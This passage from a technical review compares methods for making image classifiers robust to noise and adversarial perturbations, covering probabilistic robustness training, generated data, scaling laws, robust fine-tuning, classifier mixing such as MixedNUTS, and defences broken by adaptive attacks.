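PRBench's CVaR network does worse than its uniform-noise network on both clean accuracy and probabilistic robustness. A smaller $\rho$ could explain the low clean accuracy, since Robey and colleagues found that clean accuracy falls as $\rho$ shrinks. They also describe CVaR training as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench it takes 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD.

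### Why a small tolerance helps so much

The theory concerns two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions of equal width in $d$ dimensions, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. An attacker would push each input the full distance $\varepsilon$ towards the other class. With a tolerance of $\rho$, the best linear classifier only has to allow for a push of $v_\rho$, the distance from the ball's centre to a flat cut that removes a share $\rho$ of its volume.

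In two dimensions, a straight cut that removes 1% of a disc of radius $\varepsilon$ lies 0.93$\varepsilon$ from the centre, so tolerating errors on 1% of perturbations barely reduces the distance a model must protect. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the cut lies at about 0.04$\varepsilon$, because random changes to so many values mostly cancel out. Even a tolerance of one error in a million requires protection only to about 0.09$\varepsilon$.

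Robey and colleagues prove that, for any fixed tolerance above zero, the gap between the lowest probabilistically robust error and the lowest ordinary error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The gap doesn't shrink when the tolerance is zero.

They also prove that tolerance can reduce the amount of data needed. For some sets of classifiers, worst-case learning needs on the order of $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ examples, which is about 10 if $\rho_0$ is 0.001. Learning with a tolerance of at least $\rho_0$ needs only a constant number, as standard learning does. The proof shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that classifying photographs is one of them. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024, made public in 2025), restates the theory.

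In the model behind the first result, the best standard, probabilistic and adversarial classifiers are all the same if the two classes are equally common, so none of them loses clean accuracy. The difference is in how many errors each type of perturbation adds. The result is therefore better evidence that random noise is a mild threat in high dimensions than that adversarial training must lower clean accuracy.

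### Training on the widest region of errors

AT-PR keeps the attacks of adversarial training but chooses among their results differently. PGD looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, which Zhao compares to the tallest peak in a landscape. That peak may be so narrow that random noise hardly ever lands on it. AT-PR looks for the widest peak:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;PR(x+\delta,k)=0}k\Big].$$

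The condition $PR(x+\delta,k)=0$ means that the network is wrong everywhere within distance $k$ of the altered image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so the method approximates it:

1. Run PGD several times on each image, with different random starts, step sizes and numbers of steps.
2. From each adversarial example found, search for the nearest point where the network becomes right again. The distance to that point is $k$.
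3. Keep the example with the largest $k$.
4. Train the network on that example with the original label.

Suppose an image has only one value, which may change by up to 8 levels either way. The network is wrong for changes between 3.0 and 3.2, where the loss reaches 5, and between −7 and −4, where it reaches 2. PGD training would train on the first region if its attack found the higher peak, but correcting that region would fix only 0.2/16, or 1.25%, of random perturbations. AT-PR would train on the second region, which contains 18.75% of them.

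AT-PR can miss a wide region if none of its attack runs ends there. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the region, at least one will reach it 65% of the time with ten runs and 41% of the time with five. The original experiments used ten runs per image and PRBench used only five, so PRBench may understate what AT-PR can do.

*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 38 models. AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than ordinary adversarial training did, worked more consistently across inputs and had a smaller generalisation trade-off.

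Later tests show little or no advantage for it. In PRBench, it has slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower robust accuracy than PGD training, with practically the same probabilistic robustness. Its train-test gaps are also slightly larger. It takes 160 seconds per epoch, while KL-PGD takes 27 seconds and has higher clean and robust accuracy.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, also tested AT-PR, alongside their own method, PAT. These are their results for a small CIFAR-10 network:

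| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

AT-PR has lower clean accuracy than PGD training in all four combinations of network and dataset in the paper, the opposite of PRBench's result.

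PAT creates adversarial examples by adding random noise to each gradient step, and during training it gives less weight to examples with very high losses. It clearly improves on PGD training only under very strong noise, and its accuracy under attack is 13 points lower.

The weighting is unlikely to explain much of the gain, although the paper says it does. An example's weight is proportional to $\exp(-\beta L)$, where $L$ is its loss. With the suggested $\beta$ of 0.001, an example with a loss of 5 counts only 0.4% less than one with a loss of 1.

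The quantity PAT is meant to minimise is, apart from constants, the average loss under Gaussian noise. Corruption training, a simpler method, minimises this loss directly. The paper doesn't compare PAT with corruption training, so it can't show whether PAT's benefits justify the extra work.

### How to count misclassified images

Robey and colleagues calculated the share of images that withstand noise. For PRBench, Zhang and colleagues changed this calculation to leave out images that the network gets wrong even without noise.

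The earlier code matches the earlier definition, which compares every noisy prediction with the true label across all test images, so a "robustly wrong" answer counts as a failure. The published scores confirm this. Noise changes very few of a PGD-trained network's answers, so its score would have been close to 100% if stable wrong answers had counted as successes. It was 82.32%, just below its clean accuracy.

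Zhang and colleagues support their view by quoting a rule that for a wrongly classified sample "the robustness should be 0". But this rule supports the earlier method, because an image that scores zero still counts in the average as a failure, whereas PRBench removes it.

Both counts are legitimate. PRBench's is a form of conditional robustness, so multiplying it by clean accuracy approximately gives the earlier one. An image passes here if the network labels at least 99% of its noisy copies correctly at a radius of 0.03:

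| Training | Clean accuracy | Pass rate, correctly classified images | Pass rate, all images (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% |

The three methods that use attacks score highest on correctly classified images, but over all images uniform-noise training scores highest and PGD training scores lowest. The product of generalisation and robustness leaves out images that the network misclassifies but labels correctly in at least 99% of noisy copies. PGD training could match uniform-noise training only if almost half of its misclassified images were of this kind, which is implausible.

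### Whether separate methods are needed

Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leaves little need for separate methods, but they call this a "bold hypothesis" and acknowledge that adversarial training still has trouble balancing robustness with clean accuracy. For a system that faces only noise, the loss of clean accuracy is the main argument against the hypothesis.

Noise training beats PGD training under weak noise on the small CIFAR-10 network, and even under fairly strong noise on the five vision transformers in PRBench. At a radius of 0.08, uniform-noise training gives a higher product of accuracy and robustness than any adversarial method on all five. For the largest, ViT-L, the product is 95.2% with noise training and 86.8% with PGD, the best adversarial method. Noise training takes 82 seconds per epoch on that network, while PGD training takes 950.

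Adversarial training looks best at a radius of 0.12, where PGD training beats uniform-noise training by 13 points on the small network, but the comparison is unfair because the uniform noise used in training had a much smaller radius. Gaussian-noise training roughly equals PGD training at 0.12, which suggests that stronger training noise would close most of the gap. A fair test would train one network on uniform noise of radius 0.12 and compare it with the PGD network.

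The hypothesis is more convincing as an argument against CVaR training and AT-PR, which in PRBench take far more computation than corruption training and do worse over all images under weak noise. Corruption training can't replace adversarial training if attacks are common. PGD training becomes more reliable than uniform-noise training once attackers alter about 18% of otherwise clean inputs.

All these comparisons use simple artificial noise, which may be too easy a test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the conservative estimator from *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* to put the probabilistic robustness of a small CIFAR-10 network at about 91% at a radius of 8/255. PRBench's networks of the same architecture all score above 97% under uniform noise at about that radius. Developers should therefore compare training methods on noise recorded from the actual sensor before choosing one.

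## Adding data, scaling up and combining classifiers

Changing the loss usually gains only a point or two, while more training images and larger networks have gained much more. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept about half of its correct answers under attack. The network that led the RobustBench ranking in April 2026 keeps 78.7%, and its clean accuracy is also higher. Because both generalisation and robustness rose, the newer network is more reliable whatever share of inputs attackers alter.

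### Robust self-training

Adversarial training needs many examples, but people don't have to label all of them. In robust self-training, a classifier labels the rest:

1. Train a standard classifier on the labelled images.
2. Collect unlabelled images of the same kinds of object, and let the classifier label them.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, treating the classifier's labels as correct.

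The first classifier only has to be accurate, not robust, and Schmidt and colleagues showed that accuracy can take far fewer labelled examples than robustness. A few labelled images can therefore be enough to train a classifier that correctly labels most of the many images robust training needs. If people label 50,000 images and a classifier with 95% accuracy labels another 500,000, about 25,000 labels are wrong, less than 5% of the total.

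*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* credits a 2019 method by Carmon and colleagues with improving the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues used this method to label their 500,000 extra images, and robust accuracy at the best epoch rose by more than six points.

The method addresses a shortage of data, and the main difficulty is finding suitable images. A photograph of a lamp will get one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels even though none of them fits. The new labels will also be least reliable for cats and dogs, the classes that adversarial training already harms most.

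### Images from a generator

Developers who can't find more images can generate them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Many of these models can generate images of a requested class, so each image comes with a label.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang and colleagues added 50 million generated images to the training data. Their CIFAR-100 network still led the RobustBench ranking for that dataset, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2020 network with the same architecture at 69.15% clean and 36.88% robust accuracy. The generated images probably account for only part of these gains of about six points, because other parts of the training also changed.

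Generated images probably help because they add variety, even though the generator learned from the same training images as the classifier. In robust overfitting, a network memorises its training images, which it can't do when it sees millions of slightly different cats.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that adding more generated images helps less when their quality is low. Researchers measure quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Low quality is a problem for specialised uses, where a developer may have too few real images to train a good generator.

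A diffusion model's internal representations of images can also serve as an extra training signal. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), this raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. By contrast, some methods that target robust overfitting reportedly lower clean accuracy when the training set already includes generated images.

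### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with the size of the network and the dataset. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For perfect generated images, their main formula for the loss is

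$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ always remains. For imperfect images, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the FID.

With better generated images, developers should put more of any extra computation into training on additional images and less into enlarging the network. Given 100 times as much computation, it was best to make the network about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as many images with the worst generator, but to make it 13 times as large and use seven times as many images with one of the best.

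By this standard, the previous record network was too large and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train the network that now leads RobustBench.

Scaling up addresses both overly simple networks and data shortages, but the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited perfect images, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the current leading model.

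### People and the same attacked images

To find out why robustness might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The people were right about 64% of the time. If the people and GPT-4 would also have been right on the other 7,371 images, which the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46% and 85.31% respectively.

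The people did worse partly because the attacks had changed what the images showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

This weakens Yang and colleagues' evidence that 8/255 is a safe radius for CIFAR-10. They measured distances between training images, but an attacked image of a horse may look like another animal without being close in pixel values to any training image of that animal. An overly large radius is therefore one cause of low robust accuracy that adding data or scaling up cannot remove.

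Invalid images make up only 28% of the network's failures, so they are not the main cause. Without them, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and people's estimated accuracy is 96.46%.

The close match between the human result and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The study tested only three people, all from the research team, and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people. The human result also depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more than attacks on ordinary ones. If this trend continues, attacks on even more robust networks would produce more invalid images, and the human result would fall.

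So far, progress has been as slow as the formula predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues' network still led RobustBench two years after its release. A vision transformer trained on generated images has a reported robust accuracy of 74.97%, only 1.3 points higher than that network, with about a third as many weights. Its smaller size suggests that the formula may be too pessimistic about other architectures, since the researchers fitted it to only one type. Nobody has used close to the amount of computation needed to test the ceiling.

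### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

A developer can avoid training on hundreds of millions of images by starting with a network that has already learned general visual features from a large dataset and training it adversarially on the new task. This is called robust fine-tuning.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, from October 2026, presents a method called SAFT. It runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the 5% of weights with the largest gradients in the network's main layers, then fine-tunes only those, leaving the rest at their pretrained values. The table compares SAFT with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The network is a vision transformer with 85 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10.

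| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Peak memory | Time for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.26% | 0.00% | not given | not given |
| Adversarial, all weights | 85.04% | 41.16% | 6.55 GiB | 4.86 hours |
| Adversarial, SAFT | 82.55% | 41.61% | 5.58 GiB | 4.84 hours |
| Adversarial, LoRA | 79.51% | 38.63% | 6.13 GiB | 7.08 hours |

SAFT uses 15% less memory than full fine-tuning but saves almost no time, because it still has to calculate every gradient. Its clean accuracy is 2.5 points lower, and its robust accuracy is less than half a point higher. Full fine-tuning is therefore more reliable unless attackers alter more than about 85% of inputs. On two other transformers and two other datasets, SAFT had lower clean and robust accuracy than full fine-tuning.

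The comparison is closer on shifted data. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SAFT has 68.29% accuracy without an attack and 27.86% under PGD, compared with 69.58% and 25.21% for full fine-tuning. SAFT is more reliable on these images if attackers alter more than about a third of them.

The paper suggests that SAFT sometimes does better because changing fewer weights reduces robust overfitting. But pretraining has not removed the trade-off, since full adversarial fine-tuning still lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. The small PGD network in PRBench, which is not pretrained, has slightly lower clean accuracy but about five points higher robust accuracy.

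### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

A developer who already has an accurate network and a robust one can combine their answers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the two networks' class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is at least 0.5, since otherwise an attacker who controls the standard network's answer would control the result. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the networks label two photographs of cats, one unaltered and one attacked:

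| Photograph | Class | Standard network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Cat | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.59 |
| Unaltered | Dog | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.28 |
| Attacked | Cat | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 |
| Attacked | Truck | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43 |

The mixture classifies both versions of the photograph as "cat", although each network is wrong on one of them. The robust network misclassifies the unaltered photograph, but with such low confidence that the standard network's correct answer outweighs it. On the attacked photograph, the standard network is wrong, but the robust network is confident enough in the correct answer to outweigh the error.

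The confidence margin is the difference between a network's two highest class probabilities. An attacker can at most make the standard network give a wrong class a probability of 1, which adds $1-\alpha$ to that class in the mixture. If the robust network is right with a margin of $m$, its lead in the mixture is at least $\alpha m$. The right answer is therefore safe if

$$m\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

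With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the required margin is 0.67. If the robust network had given "cat" only 0.55 on the attacked photograph, with "truck" still at 0.05, the mixture would have answered "truck".

Mixing therefore works best if the robust network has large margins when it is right and small ones when it is wrong. Bai, Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in robust networks trained in many ways. These networks tend to have larger margins when they classify attacked images correctly than when they misclassify unaltered ones. Standard networks, however, are often most confident when an attack has fooled them.

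MixedNUTS exaggerates this difference. It rescales the robust network's raw outputs, suppresses the low ones and raises the rest to a power, which widens large margins and narrows small ones. For example, with two classes, the transformation might cube each output and multiply it by 0.2. The margin for outputs of 2.5 and 0.5 would then grow from 0.76 to 0.91, while the margin for outputs of 1.2 and 1.0 would shrink from 0.10 to 0.07.

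The method needs no further training. It attacks the robust network on a small set of images, then tries 512 settings of the transformation. For each setting, it chooses $\alpha$ so that about 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack keep a safe margin. It then picks the setting that lets the standard network overrule as many of the robust network's mistakes on unaltered images as possible. On CIFAR-100, this lets the standard network overrule about half of those mistakes.

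The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. The last column gives the range of attack shares in which MixedNUTS is more reliable than either network alone.

| Dataset | Standard network | Robust network | MixedNUTS | Attacked share that favours MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 5% to 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 17% to 90% |
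| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 7% to 71% |

The gain is largest on CIFAR-100 because the robust network loses the most clean accuracy there. The ranges are wide enough that mixing is attractive when the share of attacked inputs is uncertain.

Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that checks each input for signs of an attack and adjusts $\alpha$ accordingly. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy, so it is more reliable than MixedNUTS if attackers alter fewer than about 41% of inputs. But the extra network needs training and may miss kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest loss of clean accuracy among robust CIFAR-10 models, 4.27 points, but that loss corresponds to the 95.23% clean accuracy of adaptive smoothing.

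Mixing takes more computation because every input goes through both networks. MixedNUTS uses 25% more computation than the robust network alone on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet. The extra size doesn't seem to explain the benefit. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than a smaller one, although its training settings may not have suited its size.

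Mixing also leaves the cause of the robust network's lower accuracy in place. The mixture still relies on the standard network's fragile features for inputs where the robust network has low confidence. On data like that of Tsipras and colleagues, no mixture could be both very accurate and robust.

### MeanSparse and the need for tailored attacks

MeanSparse also needs no further training, but it modifies a single network. For each internal signal $z$, it uses the signal's average $\mu$ and a threshold $\tau$:

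$$z\;\to\;\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |z-\mu|\le\tau\\ z & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that small deviations from the average matter little for accuracy but help an attacker. If the average is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.05, an attack that moves a signal from 0.48 to 0.53 has no effect, because both values become 0.50. But an attack that moves it from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the output from 0.50 to 0.56, which is three times the change without MeanSparse.

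MeanSparse adds almost no computation, but its apparent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 disappeared under the attack that uses a smooth approximation of the operator. The operator's output is constant near the average, so its gradient there is zero and AutoAttack has little gradient information to use. The ImageNet result also reversed. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists 78.80% clean and 58.92% robust accuracy with MeanSparse, both slightly below the unmodified network's 78.92% and 59.56%. MeanSparse therefore seems to address none of the causes of lost accuracy.

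MixedNUTS could have had the same problem, because it reduces the standard network's output to a single chosen class, a step with no useful gradient. Bai, Zhou and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute for that step when attacking it. Measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 41.80% when the attack could bypass the transformation of the robust network's outputs, and 42.97% when it couldn't.

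Another defence combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. Its developers reported 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the randomness and the combination were masking the gradients, and they reduced the robust accuracy to 11% with an attack designed for the defence.
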